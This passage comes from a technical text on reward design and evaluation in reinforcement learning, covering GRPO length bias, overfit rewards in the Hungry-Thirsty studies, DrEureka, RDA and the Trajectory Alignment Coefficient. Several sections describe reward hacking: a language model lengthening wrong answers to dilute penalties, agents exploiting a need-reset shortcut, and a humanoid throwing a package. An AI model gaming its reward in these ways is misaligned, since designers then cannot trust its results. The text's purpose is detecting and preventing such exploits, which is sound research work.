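If the format reward is a pass-or-fail check worth 1 point, then every answer passed, so all the variation in the total came from the hint reward and the format reward provided no further training signal. A reply in the thread explains that the zero loss the user was worried about is normal. The advantages in each group add up to zero, so the main part of the loss is also zero, even though its gradient still changes the model. The loss therefore can't be used to measure progress in this setting.

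Verma reports that in veRL, another training library, a reward function often receives only the text of the answer and the reference solution. A designer who wants to log tool calls or retrieved passages has to extract them from the text, and an extraction error can look like bad behaviour by the model. *Training Metrics* (2026), from veRL-Omni, a related library for diffusion models, lists the share of groups with no spread in rewards and the average spread within groups. It suggests that a share persistently above 0.5 means the reward has saturated or the questions are too easy or too hard. A falling average spread usually gives an earlier warning.

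Averages can't answer questions that the designer thinks of later, so Verma proposes saving a record of each answer as well. Besides the reward terms and run details covered earlier, it contains:

- the full text of the answer, and a short code that identifies the question
- every tool call and a digest of what the tool returned
- whether the answer matched the reference and used the retrieved text
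- the number of searches, and how repetitive they were
- flags for answers that hit the length limit or that the program could not parse
- the version of the parser as well as of the reward code

With the full text, the designer can rescore old answers after fixing a bug in the reward. The designer can also use the question code and training step to reassemble each group and calculate the spread of every term within it. If the files get too large, Verma suggests keeping every record from evaluations and a sample of those from training.

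### When answers get longer

Longer answers during training may contain useful reasoning or just padding. Mean length can't distinguish the two, and it can also rise because a batch contains harder questions, so the designer should measure it on a fixed set of questions.

The length limit also makes mean length and accuracy harder to interpret. Suppose the limit is 8,000 tokens and, of eight answers, six finish at 2,000 and two reach the limit. The mean length is 3,500 for all answers and 2,000 for finished ones. If four of the eight reach the limit, the overall mean rises to 5,000, but the mean for finished answers is still 2,000. The grader will probably mark an unfinished answer wrong, so accuracy may fall even if the reasoning up to that point was sound. Raising the limit in an evaluation would show how many of those answers the model could have completed.

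Length can also grow because of how the algorithm calculates its loss. The original GRPO loss divides each answer's contribution by its number of tokens. A wrong answer with an advantage of −0.5 then gets a penalty of 0.0025 per token if it has 200 tokens, but only 0.00025 if it has 2,000. The model can therefore reduce the penalty on each token by making its wrong answers longer. Hugging Face's documentation describes this bias and a version of the loss that divides by a constant instead. Verma recommends averaging within each answer to stop length from growing, but that calculation dilutes the penalty in this example. Plotting the lengths of correct and incorrect answers separately helps, because growth mainly in the incorrect ones would point to this bias.

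Liu, Dong and colleagues' maths experiments give some idea of how much length a model needs. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with one reward for correctness and another for staying within 4,000 tokens, and tested it with a much higher limit. The table gives their GDPO results on three sets of held-out problems, with the share of answers over 4,000 tokens in brackets:

| Test | Before training | Length reward for any answer | Length reward only for correct answers |
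|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 93.6% (26.0%) | 93.9% (0.1%) | 93.9% (1.4%) |
| AMC | 82.9% (57.2%) | 84.0% (0.3%) | 85.9% (3.8%) |
| AIME | 55.4% (85.6%) | 53.1% (0.2%) | 57.7% (12.3%) |

On MATH and AMC, almost all of the model's longest answers were unnecessary. On AIME, the hardest of the three, accuracy fell by 2.3 points when nearly every answer had to be short, and rose above its original level when the gated reward allowed some long ones. Training also improved the model's maths, so these differences don't measure the effect of length alone. AIME accuracy fell further, to 50.2%, with GRPO and the ungated reward.

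Lowering the weight of the ungated length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference to how many answers ran over the limit. This was also true with GDPO, so GRPO's division by the group's spread can't be the whole explanation. Liu, Dong and colleagues attribute the small effect to the length reward being much easier to earn than the correctness reward.

In the same experiments, tracking the maximum answer length revealed a problem that the length reward did not show. With a smaller model, both algorithms reached a nearly perfect length score within about 100 steps and kept it. After about 400 steps of GRPO, however, the longest answer in each batch grew sharply and correctness began to fall. One overlong answer among 500 lowers the average length score by only 0.002, whether it exceeds the limit by one token or by thousands.

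An agent can also improve while doing less. As Lin and colleagues' medical agent earned more reward, its responses got shorter. On a Chinese test of difficult web searches, the average number of tool calls per correct answer fell from 28.1 to 24.0, while the share of runs that finished within the limits rose from 67.6% to 72.5%. A sudden increase in activity can be a bad sign. In a series of failed runs, Verma saw a jump in the number of turns per question about 15 steps before the reward fell. He suggests a warning when turns reach 1.5 times the usual number, a rule of thumb based on his own runs.

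A designer can test for padding by cutting the model's reasoning short. The designer takes a fixed set of held-out questions, stops the reasoning at half its usual length, asks for a final answer and compares accuracy with the uninterrupted version. If accuracy stays the same, the second half contributed little on those questions. A drop is harder to interpret, because the lost reasoning may have been useful or the interruption itself may have hurt performance. This is a better test than checking whether longer answers are more often correct. Models tend to write more on hard questions, so long answers can have lower accuracy even when the extra reasoning helps.

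## Testing the reward on new seeds, algorithms and environments

When a designer repeatedly trains a policy, reads the record and edits the reward, they select a reward that did well in those particular runs. Its success may depend on lucky seeds, or on the algorithm, settings and environment the designer used. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues) calls a reward *overfit* if some other reward does worse in the conditions the designer tested but better across all the conditions that matter.

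Booth and colleagues also ran the survey cited in the first section, in which 92% of practitioners had designed their most recent reward by trial and error. Of the 24 participants, 18 had judged the reward by watching the finished agent, 15 by plotting a measure of performance and six by plotting the return. The EUREKA paper also cites this survey as showing that 89% found their rewards suboptimal, but the survey's own counts give 83% at most, because four of the 24 said they had seen no suboptimal behaviour after training.

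### Why the best of many rewards looks too good

Suppose a designer compares 16 rewards that all have a true success rate of 50%, and estimates each rate from 100 test episodes. Each estimate then has a standard error of 0.05. The highest of 16 normally distributed estimates is on average 1.77 standard errors, or about 0.09, above the true rate, so the winning reward will seem to succeed about 59% of the time on average. With 80 rewards, the average excess is 0.12.

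The standard error also has to include the variation between training runs. If a search trains only once with each reward, and the success rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.2, the measured success rate of the best of 16 rewards will be about 0.35 too high.

If the rewards' true success rates differ, part of the winner's lead is real. When those rates have a standard deviation of 0.05, the same as the error, about half of the winner's lead over the average is luck.

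The final score should therefore come from fresh runs that played no part in choosing the reward. If the designer retests three finalists and picks the best, the winner's retest score is again too high, by about 0.04 if the three are equally good. If the designer edits the reward after seeing the fresh runs, the edited version needs new ones.

### The Hungry-Thirsty experiments

Booth and colleagues tested how much a reward's success depends on the learner. They used a version of Singh and colleagues' grid world from the first section. The task score is again the number of steps without hunger, and an episode lasts 200 steps. After drinking, the agent becomes thirsty again with probability 0.1 at each step. A reward function is a list of four numbers, one for each combination of hunger and thirst.

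They tested 5,196 of these rewards with Q-learning, a basic algorithm that learns a Q-function from experience. For each reward and setting, they trained ten agents for 2,000 episodes and added up the task score over all of training. Both slow learning and bad final behaviour lower this total.

One reward gave 0.1 when the agent was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. In 1,000 new runs per setting, its total averaged about 94,000 with a discount factor (γ) of 0.8 and 13,000 with 0.99. One possible reason is that a constant reward of −1 has a discounted sum of −5 with γ = 0.8 but −100 with γ = 0.99, so the agent's forecasts of future reward may need much longer to settle.

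The rankings of the rewards also changed. Booth and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau, which is roughly the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Tau between the rankings at discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 was 0.07, so the better of two rewards at 0.99 would also be better at 0.8 only about 53% of the time. Tau between the rankings at learning rates of 0.05 and 0.25 was 0.11.

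These correlations probably exaggerate the problem. Each score is an average of only ten runs, and many of the 5,196 rewards must be nearly equally good, so chance alone would reorder them. The correlation between two batches of runs with identical settings would be a useful baseline.

The reward that came first with γ = 0.99 gave −0.05 when the agent was hungry and 0.5 when it was not. Booth and colleagues ran it 1,000 more times in each of four settings:

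| Discount factor | Learning rate | Average total score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.05 | 98,000 |
| 0.8 | 0.05 | 107,000 |
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 101,000 |
| 0.99 | 0.25 | 54,000 |

This reward worked well with all three discount factors but lost almost half its score at the higher learning rate. The reruns also revealed a selection effect at γ = 0.8. A different reward had come first in the original search by chance, but it averaged 88,000 in the 1,000 new runs, compared with 107,000 for the reward in the table.

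Booth and colleagues then compared four learning algorithms on 107 rewards that people had written. Tau was between −0.08 and 0.13 for five of the six pairs of algorithms. It was 0.25 for PPO and A2C, which are closely related. The best reward for both was the task score, which gives 1 for each step without hunger and 0 otherwise.

Booth and colleagues picked out one reward because its scores differed so much between algorithms: 232,055 with DDQN and 107 with A2C. In 30 new runs, the averages were about 139,000 with DDQN and 15,000 with A2C, so the gap persisted but shrank by nearly half.

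### What experts designed

In the same study, 30 people with experience of reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, each had an hour to choose a reward, an algorithm and its settings for Hungry-Thirsty. The ten whose agents scored highest would earn a $10 bonus. Participants tried about four different rewards each, on average.

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward that misspecified the task. Booth and colleagues tested each reward by calculating an approximately optimal policy for it instead of training an agent, so exploration and unlucky seeds could not have caused these failures. A reward passed only if its policy matched the best policy's task score in every arrangement of food and water.

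Many of the faulty rewards worked in some arrangements. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 rewards were correct, compared with 14 when they were in opposite corners. One participant gave 0.5 to an agent that was hungry but not thirsty, 0.5 to one that was thirsty but not hungry, 1 to one that was neither and −0.05 to one that was both. With food and water far apart, the best policy under this reward was to stay hungry and avoid thirst.

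Distance matters because thirst returns at random. In the smaller of the study's two grids, the longest trip from water to food took nine steps, and an agent would be thirsty again before finishing it about 61% of the time, compared with 27% for a three-step trip. The program chose a new arrangement whenever a participant trained a new agent, so someone who trained three agents had about a 30% chance of never seeing food and water in opposite corners.

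Booth and colleagues trace many of the errors to participants ranking the four states by how desirable they seemed, without considering how rewards add up over time. Of the 30 participants, 83% did this at some point, while only 30% mentioned accumulation. One participant gave a reward of 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty, because this was better than being thirsty. Under that reward function, the agent's best strategy was to keep drinking and collect the 0.3 indefinitely.

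The study also reports that 68% of participants overfit their rewards. This figure covers the 22 who had tried several rewards and whose final choice was correct in the easier arrangements. Booth and colleagues trained agents on all of each participant's rewards with standard versions of DDQN, PPO and A2C. For 15 of the 22, with at least one algorithm, agents trained on an abandoned reward scored at least 20,000 points more than agents trained on the final choice, which is equivalent to four more steps without hunger per episode.

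This doesn't mean that 15 final rewards failed with another algorithm, because a typical final choice was compared with about three abandoned rewards under three algorithms. That gave it around nine chances to lose, and some of the losses may have been luck. The test also didn't use the participants' own algorithms and settings. Still, some cases were extreme. One participant's abandoned reward scored 138,092 with DDQN, while their final choice scored 1,031.

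The finding that 53% misstated the task is therefore stronger than the 68% figure. Both come from one small grid world, where the task score was known exactly.

### A retesting procedure

A designer can look for these problems by retraining under changed conditions:

1. Fix the reward code, the weights, the training settings and the rule for choosing a checkpoint. Write down what score would count as a pass.
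2. Train with new seeds.
3. Change the learner, for example by doubling the learning rate or using a second algorithm.
4. Change the environment, for example the friction, the robot's mass or the starting positions.
5. Train for two or three times as long, and with a larger network if possible.

Each condition should also include a baseline, such as the previous reward or the task score alone. If both rewards do worse on a slippery floor, the task has probably become harder. If only the new reward does worse, the designer has probably tuned it to the original floor.

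Longer training and larger networks can expose loopholes that a weaker learner misses, as in Pan and colleagues' traffic and Riverraid experiments.

Changing the discount factor needs more care because it changes which policy is best. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that if the only reward comes at the goal and γ = 1, an episode of 10 steps has the same return as one of 10,000, so the agent isn't rewarded for reaching the goal sooner. A higher γ can also turn a sound reward into a faulty one. In the earlier circling example with a forward bonus of 0.02, finishing had a much higher discounted return than circling when γ was 0.99. When γ is 0.9995, circling has the higher return, at 10.96 compared with 10.75 for finishing.

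The designer can test a finished policy in altered environments before retraining it. *DrEureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2024) changes one physical parameter at a time, such as friction or gravity, and records the range in which the policy still succeeds. This takes little compute because it needs only rollouts, but it can miss failures that occur when two parameters change together. It also tests the policy rather than the reward, since a policy trained with the same reward under the altered conditions might have succeeded.

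A designer can also test a reward by adding a shortcut that was absent when the reward was tuned. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (2026) builds on an experiment in which agents earned reward for satisfying simulated needs and could also take an easy action that reset those needs. The agents learned to use the reset and stopped solving the task, although solving it was still the best policy under that reward. To find out whether rewards chosen by automatic search avoid this problem, the paper selects rewards with the shortcut absent, then retrains agents with a free reset available. It also tests the selected rewards on a task that the search did not use.

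Testing on unused tasks is equally important for methods that write rewards. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) tested 30 design choices for such methods, many of them from published systems, on nine tasks. Only four clearly helped, though many of the other results were inconclusive. The researchers then tuned their own method on four robot-arm tasks and stopped at the 24th configuration, which scored 0.21 higher on the benchmark than the starting method. Tuning on the same tasks probably inflated this lead. But the tuned method still beat the starting method across 21 tasks, even when the researchers excluded the seven tasks they had used during development.

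No list of changes to test covers everything. *Inverse Reward Design* describes a robot whose reward depends on a terrain classifier that was not trained on lava, so on lava both the classifier's output and the reward are meaningless. A designer who didn't think of lava when writing the reward may not think to test for it either.

### Intervals and averages for a few runs

Retesting usually produces only a few runs per condition, so the average needs a confidence interval. One common way to compute it is the *bootstrap*, which draws thousands of new samples from the recorded runs, each the same size as the original set and with repeats allowed. Each sample is averaged, and the middle 95% of these averages form the interval.

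The bootstrap is unreliable with very few runs because its interval can't extend beyond the best and worst observed results. If a run is equally likely to land above or below the true average, three runs have a 25% chance of all landing on the same side. A "95%" interval from three runs can then contain the true average at most 75% of the time. The limit rises to 94% with five runs and 99.8% with ten. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) also found that bootstrap intervals from three runs were too narrow.

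That paper recommends a *stratified* bootstrap for results from several tasks. It resamples the runs separately within each task, then computes one score across all tasks. Combining tasks makes the interval more reliable when each task has only a few runs, but it reveals little about any single task.

For one task, a Student's t interval is a reasonable alternative if the results are roughly normal. It extends 4.3 standard errors either side of the average with three runs, 2.8 with five and 2.3 with ten. If runs either succeed or fail completely, counting successes is better. A reward that works in only 55% of runs would still produce five successes out of five 5% of the time.

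The paper also recommends the *interquartile mean*, which *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) describes as the average of the middle 50% of runs. Suppose eight runs have success rates of 0, 0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 1. The ordinary mean is 0.66. The interquartile mean, which leaves out the two lowest and two highest runs, is 0.85.

The interquartile mean is less sensitive to unusual runs than the ordinary mean, and it needs fewer runs than the median for a similarly narrow confidence interval. But a designer testing a reward may care most about the runs that failed, so the number of failures should appear beside the interquartile mean. A *performance profile*, which plots the share of runs that reach each score, also shows the failures.

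*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls a result from one seed "an anecdote" and recommends correcting for multiple comparisons. The simplest correction divides the permitted error by the number of comparisons. With five retest conditions, each interval must be a 99% interval for the whole set to have 95% confidence.

### From simulation to hardware

A real robot is the strictest test of a reward tuned in simulation, because the motors, surfaces and sensors all differ from the simulated ones. In *DrEureka*, Ma and colleagues ran this test on the Go1, a small four-legged robot that had to walk forward at 2 metres per second along a 5-metre track.

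DrEureka predicts that ordinary Eureka rewards will transfer badly from simulation. A simulated robot can often score higher by overexerting its motors or moving unnaturally, so a search that keeps the highest-scoring rewards favours those without safety terms. DrEureka therefore asks GPT-4 for rewards that also keep the body steady, the leg movements smooth and the joints within their limits.

They also used *domain randomisation*, which varies physical properties such as friction and mass during training so that the policy learns to cope with differences. GPT-4 proposed 16 sets of ranges for these properties, and Ma and colleagues tested the resulting policies on the real robot:

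| Reward | Randomisation in training | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | None | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka | None | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka | Designed by people | 1.35 | 4.83 |
| DrEureka | Average of GPT-4's 16 sets | 1.66 | 4.64 |
| Designed by people | Designed by people | 1.32 | 4.17 |

The first two rows give the fairest comparison of the rewards, since neither policy had randomisation. The Eureka policy could not walk, while the DrEureka policy covered most of the track. This is good evidence that a reward can be the best found by a search in simulation and still fail completely on hardware. It is weaker evidence about how often this happens, because the comparison covers only one reward from each kind of search, on one robot.

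Randomisation also affected the results, and poorly chosen ranges did worse than no randomisation. When GPT-4 had to choose ranges without knowing which values the policy could handle, 15 of the 16 resulting policies moved jerkily and dangerously. A policy may therefore fail on hardware even though its reward is sound, so the designer should check the randomisation before rewriting the reward.

Reporting only the best policy can inflate hardware results too. Ma and colleagues also trained a robot hand to rotate a cube. The best of 16 policies turned it by 9.39 radians in up to 20 seconds, compared with 3.24 for the human design. The average over all 16 was 4.67 radians, and these policies dropped the cube after 16.3 seconds on average, while the human design held it for the full 20. Simulation could not identify the best policy in advance, because each had trained under different conditions.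 The average is therefore a better guide to what a designer would get from one policy chosen without testing all 16 on the robot.

### When one algorithm is enough

One could reply that a reward only has to work with the algorithm in use. Singh, Lewis and Barto support this by defining the best reward as the one that works best for a given agent. If a company trains one policy, tests it thoroughly and never retrains it, it hardly matters that the reward would have failed with A2C.

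The reply is much weaker if anyone will retrain the agent. A new version of the training library may change the default learning rate, and a larger budget may allow longer runs. The reply also fails when researchers use the reward to compare algorithms. Booth and colleagues give the example of removing one part of an algorithm to see whether that part helps. If the designer tuned the reward with the part in place, performance may fall without it even if the part is useless.

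If a second algorithm fails only because it learns too slowly from the reward, the designer can keep using the first. But if the second algorithm earns more reward than the first and has a lower task score, the reward itself is faulty, and the first algorithm may exploit the same fault with more training.

Booth and colleagues recommend defining two reward functions, a fixed one that states the task and another that helps a particular algorithm learn. A designer who changes the algorithm can then retune the second function and still compare the results on the first. This shaping may not be necessary. In their study, 97% of the participants shaped their rewards, although every available algorithm could learn Hungry-Thirsty from the task score alone.

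## Checking the behaviour and the reward against human judgement

A reward can pass every retest and still produce the wrong behaviour, because very different behaviours can have the same statistics and the task score can miss part of what the designer wanted. To find such problems, someone has to look at the behaviour itself or check whether the reward ranks behaviours as a person would.

As an example of the first problem, suppose a humanoid has to move a package 5 metres to a target, and the reward is 1 point for each metre the package gets closer. One policy pushes the package there over 500 steps, and another throws it there in 50. Both have a logged reward of 5 and a success rate of 1, and the throwing policy's shorter episodes look like an improvement. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return, counted from when the package starts to move, is about 1.0 for pushing and 4.0 for throwing,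 so training favours the throw. The log would reveal the throwing only if the designer had thought to record the package's speed or the robot's contact with it.

The EUREKA paper provides evidence of the second problem. The task score for a running humanoid rewards speed, so Ma and colleagues compared two humanoids. They trained the first with the best reward from their usual search. For the second, a person described in words what was wrong with its running, and GPT-4 revised the reward accordingly. Ma and colleagues then showed a video of each humanoid, in random order, to 20 people who were new to the project. A large majority preferred the second, which ran a bit slower but had a safer, more stable gait.

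If viewers had no real preference, 15 or more of 20 would choose the same policy only about 4% of the time, so a majority that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The study shows that a task score can miss something people care about, but it can't show how often this happens because viewers compared only two policies.

### Reviewing rollouts with a vision-language model

Watching videos takes time, and a search that trains dozens of policies produces more of them than most designers can review. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, gave this job to a vision-language model, a language model that can also interpret images. Their system, RDA, starts from a written instruction and works as follows:

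1. The model, GPT-5, splits the instruction into subtasks and writes several reward functions, with a reward term for each subtask.
2. The program trains a policy with each reward function, then records videos of it together with the values of the terms.
3. GPT-5 reviews each video, gives every subtask a score from 0 to 1 and explains the score in words.
4. The program selects the reward function whose videos have the highest average score.
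5. GPT-5 rewords any subtasks that were too vague and writes new reward functions to correct the failures it saw.

Each search has five rounds. Lee and colleagues used four reward functions per round for 12 ManiSkill tasks, in which a robot handles objects on a table, and eight per round for four HumanoidBench tasks, which involve moving the whole body. Each search therefore trained 20 policies for a ManiSkill task and 40 for a HumanoidBench task.

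The comparison of RDA with Eureka used the same language model, instructions, training settings and amount of computation for both. Each benchmark's own test measured the success rate. Another model, GPT-4.1, judged *alignment*, meaning how closely the behaviour followed the instruction, from five videos of each policy. It rated each video four times on a five-point scale, and the average was converted to a score from 0 to 1.

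| Reward | ManiSkill alignment | ManiSkill success | HumanoidBench alignment | HumanoidBench success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RDA | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| Eureka | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Written by people | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Success only | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.00 |

The paper's text gives somewhat higher figures for the human-written rewards on HumanoidBench (0.25 for alignment and 0.08 for success), but these are still far below those of the other two methods.

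On the tabletop tasks, training statistics alone were nearly as useful as video. There are fewer ways to put a block in the right place than to carry a package across a room, so success and good behaviour mostly coincided. On HumanoidBench, RDA had much higher alignment and Eureka had a higher success rate. Each system did better on the measure it used to select rewards, since Eureka keeps the reward with the highest task score and RDA keeps the one with the best videos. With four tasks and three seeds, each average covers only 12 runs. If every run had either succeeded or failed completely, the gap in success rate would be little more than one run.

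### The thrown package

One HumanoidBench instruction was to walk to a package, stand behind it, maintain contact and push it to the goal. Eureka's policy threw the package to the goal instead. The throw passed the benchmark's test, so the result gave Eureka no signal to revise the reward.

RDA's first policies also moved the package wrongly, by leaning on it with the upper body. In one round, GPT-5 scored the subtask "place both hands on the rear face of the box" at 0.5. Its comments described the robot leaning on the box and cited a hand-contact term of only 0.14 and 0.25 at two points in the episode. The assessment therefore used the record of individual terms as well as the video, and each helped to explain the other. For example, a low contact value alone could mean that the robot never reached the box.

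GPT-5 then reworded the subtask to require continuous contact with both hands. It also gated the reward for moving the box forward, like the gated rewards for language models, by multiplying it by the lower of the two hands' contact values. If one hand has a contact value of 1 and the other 0, the average is 0.5 but the lower value is 0, so the robot earns nothing for moving the box.

RDA's success rate on this task reached 1 within the first two rounds, when its alignment was only about 0.30. Alignment then rose to 0.68 by the end of the search, compared with 0.28 for Eureka. The success rate could not have guided this later rise because it was already at its maximum. An alignment of 0.68 corresponds to an average rating of about 3.7 out of 5, so the final behaviour could still have been better.

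### How far to trust a model's judgement

The alignment results depend on a language model's ratings. Lee and colleagues used one OpenAI model to choose the rewards and another to rate the resulting policies. The two models may miss the same faults or favour the same styles of movement. If so, RDA would score well partly because its rewards encouraged what such models favour, as with the language-model graders that gave higher scores for features a flawed reward had encouraged. A simple check would be to have several people rate a random sample of the same videos, without knowing which system produced each one, and compare their ratings with the model's.

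The choice of instruction matters too. HumanoidBench has no written instructions, so Lee and colleagues wrote them from the benchmark's task definitions. Throwing the package violates the requirement to maintain contact, which the benchmark's success test does not check. The comparison is still fair to Eureka because it received the same instruction. But RDA can only detect departures from the written instruction, so it might accept a policy that pushed the package correctly while kicking over a chair.

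Lee and colleagues also added RDA's parts to Eureka one at a time, testing each version on the package task and on a task in which a robot plugs in a charger. The averages were:

| Version | Alignment | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka | 0.31 | 0.50 |
| Continuing training from the best earlier policy | 0.35 | 0.55 |
| Adding the review of videos | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| Adding subtasks (full RDA) | 0.84 | 1.00 |

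Reviewing the videos clearly made the largest difference. Part of the rise in alignment probably comes from the charger task, which only RDA solved in the main comparison. A robot that never plugs in the charger can't follow the instruction well, so the figures reflect both completing a difficult task and completing a task in the intended way.

The number of reward functions per round also had a large effect. With one function per round, RDA's alignment was 0.46 and its success rate 0.20, compared with 0.84 and 1.00 with eight. Even with good feedback, then, RDA still had to try many rewards, and each one required a full training run.

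Lee and colleagues also mention that the model can process only a limited amount of video, costs a lot to run and sometimes misses fine details. They add that RDA struggled when an early subtask conflicted with a later one. In a basketball task, for example, the reward for catching the ball discouraged the robot from throwing it.

A designer can use the same procedure without a model. Writing the subtasks down before watching any videos makes it harder to accept whatever the robot does. Scoring each subtask separately is more useful than forming an overall impression, because a low score points to the reward term that needs work. When a video reveals a fault, the designer can start logging a quantity that would expose it, such as the package's speed, so that nobody has to spot the fault by eye in later runs.

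### Why returns under different rewards are not comparable

Reviewing videos tests a trained policy. The designer can also test the reward function directly, without any training, by checking how it ranks recorded behaviour. The check uses rankings because the size of a return means little by itself.

Potential-based shaping cannot change which policy is best. Suppose two rollouts start in the same state and have returns of 10 and 7. The designer adds a shaping term whose potential is 4 in the starting state and zero at the end. This subtracts 4 from both returns, making them 6 and 3, so the first rollout is still better by 3 points.

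Suppose one training run uses the original reward and learns the worse behaviour, while another uses the shaped reward and learns the better one. The logged returns would be 7 and 6, so a designer who compared them would keep the worse policy. Rescaling causes the same problem. Multiplying every weight by 10 raises the original returns to 100 and 70 without improving any behaviour.

Muslimani and colleagues proved that potential-based shaping is guaranteed to preserve the ranking only if the behaviours being compared have the same starting conditions. If the first rollout starts where the potential is 4 and the second where it is 0, the returns become 6 and 7, which reverses the order. Rollouts should therefore start from the same state, or from states drawn from the same distribution.

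They also proved that multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding a constant to every step preserves the ranking, but the proof assumes that episodes never end. Under that assumption, adding 1 to every step raises all returns by 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. In an ordinary task, episodes end at different times, so the same change would add about 39 to the return of a 50-step episode and almost 100 to that of a 640-step one. The constant then acts as a survival bonus and can change which behaviour is best.

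To compare two versions of a reward, the designer can save rollouts from both training runs and calculate every rollout's return under both versions. If both versions rank the rollouts in the same order, the revision has changed little except the scale, at least for those behaviours. If the rankings differ, the rollouts that changed position are the most useful to watch.

### Measuring the distance between two rewards

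Researchers have developed more systematic ways to compare reward functions without training. The best known is EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), which Gleave and colleagues published in 2021. It first converts both rewards to a standard form that removes any potential-based shaping. The conversion adjusts the reward for each move using the average rewards for leaving the two states involved. Shaping also changes these averages, so the adjustment cancels its effect exactly.

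EPIC then takes a large sample of moves and calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted rewards. The distance is

D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

The distance is 0 when the adjusted rewards are perfectly correlated, about 0.71 when they are uncorrelated, and 1 when they are perfectly negatively correlated. Two versions of a reward that differ only in scale and potential-based shaping therefore have a distance of 0.

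The result depends on which moves are in the sample, and EPIC's sample may include physically impossible ones, such as a car jumping to the other side of a city. Wulfe and colleagues reduced this problem in 2022 with a distance that takes the environment's dynamics into account. STARC, which Skalse and colleagues published in 2024, is a general framework for such distances. Some of them give a proven upper limit on how much return an agent could lose by optimising one reward instead of the other.

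All of these methods compare one reward with another, so they measure correctness only if one of the two is already known to be right. Muslimani and colleagues consider this requirement impractical for most reward design, because a designer with a correct reward would usually not need a new one. The main exception is a designer who has a trusted reward that is hard to learn from and wants to check that an easier version has the same meaning. Without a trusted reward, a small distance between two drafts may only mean that both have the same fault.

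### The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient

Muslimani and colleagues therefore use human judgement as the reference. A person compares pairs of recorded trajectories and picks the better one in each pair. The *Trajectory Alignment Coefficient* (TAC) measures how closely the reward function agrees with these choices. It uses discounted returns, so it evaluates the reward together with its discount factor.

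Let P be the number of pairs on which the person and the reward agree and Q the number on which they disagree. X₀ is the number of pairs that only the reward ranks as equal, and Y₀ the number that only the person ranks as equal. The score is

TAC = (P − Q) / √((P + Q + X₀)(P + Q + Y₀)).

It is 1 for complete agreement and −1 for complete disagreement. Without ties, it is the share of agreements minus the share of disagreements.

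In the driving task from earlier sections, a safe trip has a return of 10, staying parked has a return of 0, and a crash has a return of −50. A risky policy that crashes one time in ten has an average return of 4. The ranking by return is therefore safe, risky, parked, crash, while most people would probably rank them safe, parked, risky, crash. The two rankings agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, risky versus parked, so TAC is (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67.

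A tie lowers TAC less than a disagreement does. If the reward had given the parked car and the risky driver the same return, TAC would be 5/√(6 × 5) = 0.91.

The person doesn't need to compare every pair, which is useful when some are hard to judge. But TAC gives every pair the same weight. With 15 pairs and no ties, one disagreement lowers the score from 1 to 0.87, whether the reward reversed the order of two almost identical trips or ranked a crash above a safe arrival. The designer should therefore check which pairs the person and the reward ranked differently, as well as the score.

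### Choosing between rewards

Muslimani and colleagues (2025) asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between pairs of reward functions for Hungry-Thirsty, the grid world in which Booth and colleagues had found that experts often misspecify the reward. Participants had videos of 12 trajectories and a domain expert's ranking of them. For some choices, they saw only these and the reward functions. For others, they also saw each reward's TAC, either alone or with a plot comparing the reward's ranking with the expert's.

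The researchers trained agents on both rewards in each pair, using three algorithms and a range of settings, to find out which reward was better. When participants saw only the reward functions, they chose the better one 65% of the time, and six of the 11 did no better than guessing. One participant wrote that it was "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen". Participants were right 93% of the time with TAC and 95% with TAC and the plot. The average workload they reported, on a scale from 1 to 7, was 3.2 with the reward functions alone, 2.0 with TAC, and 1.8 with TAC and the plot.

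Three details make this weaker evidence for practical use than the percentages suggest:

- The expert's ranking came from the task score, which later decided which reward was better. A real expert's ranking would contain mistakes, and might reflect concerns that no score measures.
- Most of the pairs were very unequal. In 11 of the 12, agents trained on the worse reward spent fewer than two steps per episode without hunger, while those trained on the better one managed about 30 to 52. Rewards that a designer is seriously considering may be much closer.
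- Participants made their choices faster with TAC, but this doesn't include the time a real expert would need to rank the trajectories. The difference in time was also not statistically significant after correcting for several comparisons.

The study therefore mainly shows that practitioners struggle to predict a reward's effect from its formula, and that an accurate ranking of a few trajectories can help them avoid very bad choices.

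### Tuning a reward for Lunar Lander

Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026), in *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, used a more realistic task. Another 11 practitioners set the eight weights of the reward for Lunar Lander, the spacecraft simulation from earlier. One of the researchers acted as the domain expert and judged 148 pairs of video clips without seeing any scores. Each participant could watch 15 of these pairs.

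All eleven participants saw the new return of both trajectories in every pair whenever they changed a weight, and six also saw the TAC. The other five could have counted the agreements themselves, so the experiment tested whether summarising information that both groups already had was helpful.

The researchers then trained agents on each participant's final reward, using five seeds, and measured how often the spacecraft touched down on the pad. The average success rate was 0.63 for participants who saw TAC and 0.20 for those who did not (p = 0.042). The TAC group also reported a lower workload, 2.8 compared with 4.1 on a seven-point scale. Tuning was still slow. Participants changed the weights an average of 44 times with TAC and 50 times without it.

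With so few participants, the individual results are more informative than the averages. Here they are in order of the final reward's TAC:

| TAC of final reward | Participant saw TAC | Landing success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.81 | Yes | 99% |
| 0.76 | Yes | 100% |
| 0.75 | Yes | 60% |
| 0.73 | Yes | 17% |
| 0.68 | No | 0% |
| 0.64 | No | 99% |
| 0.62 | Yes | 100% |
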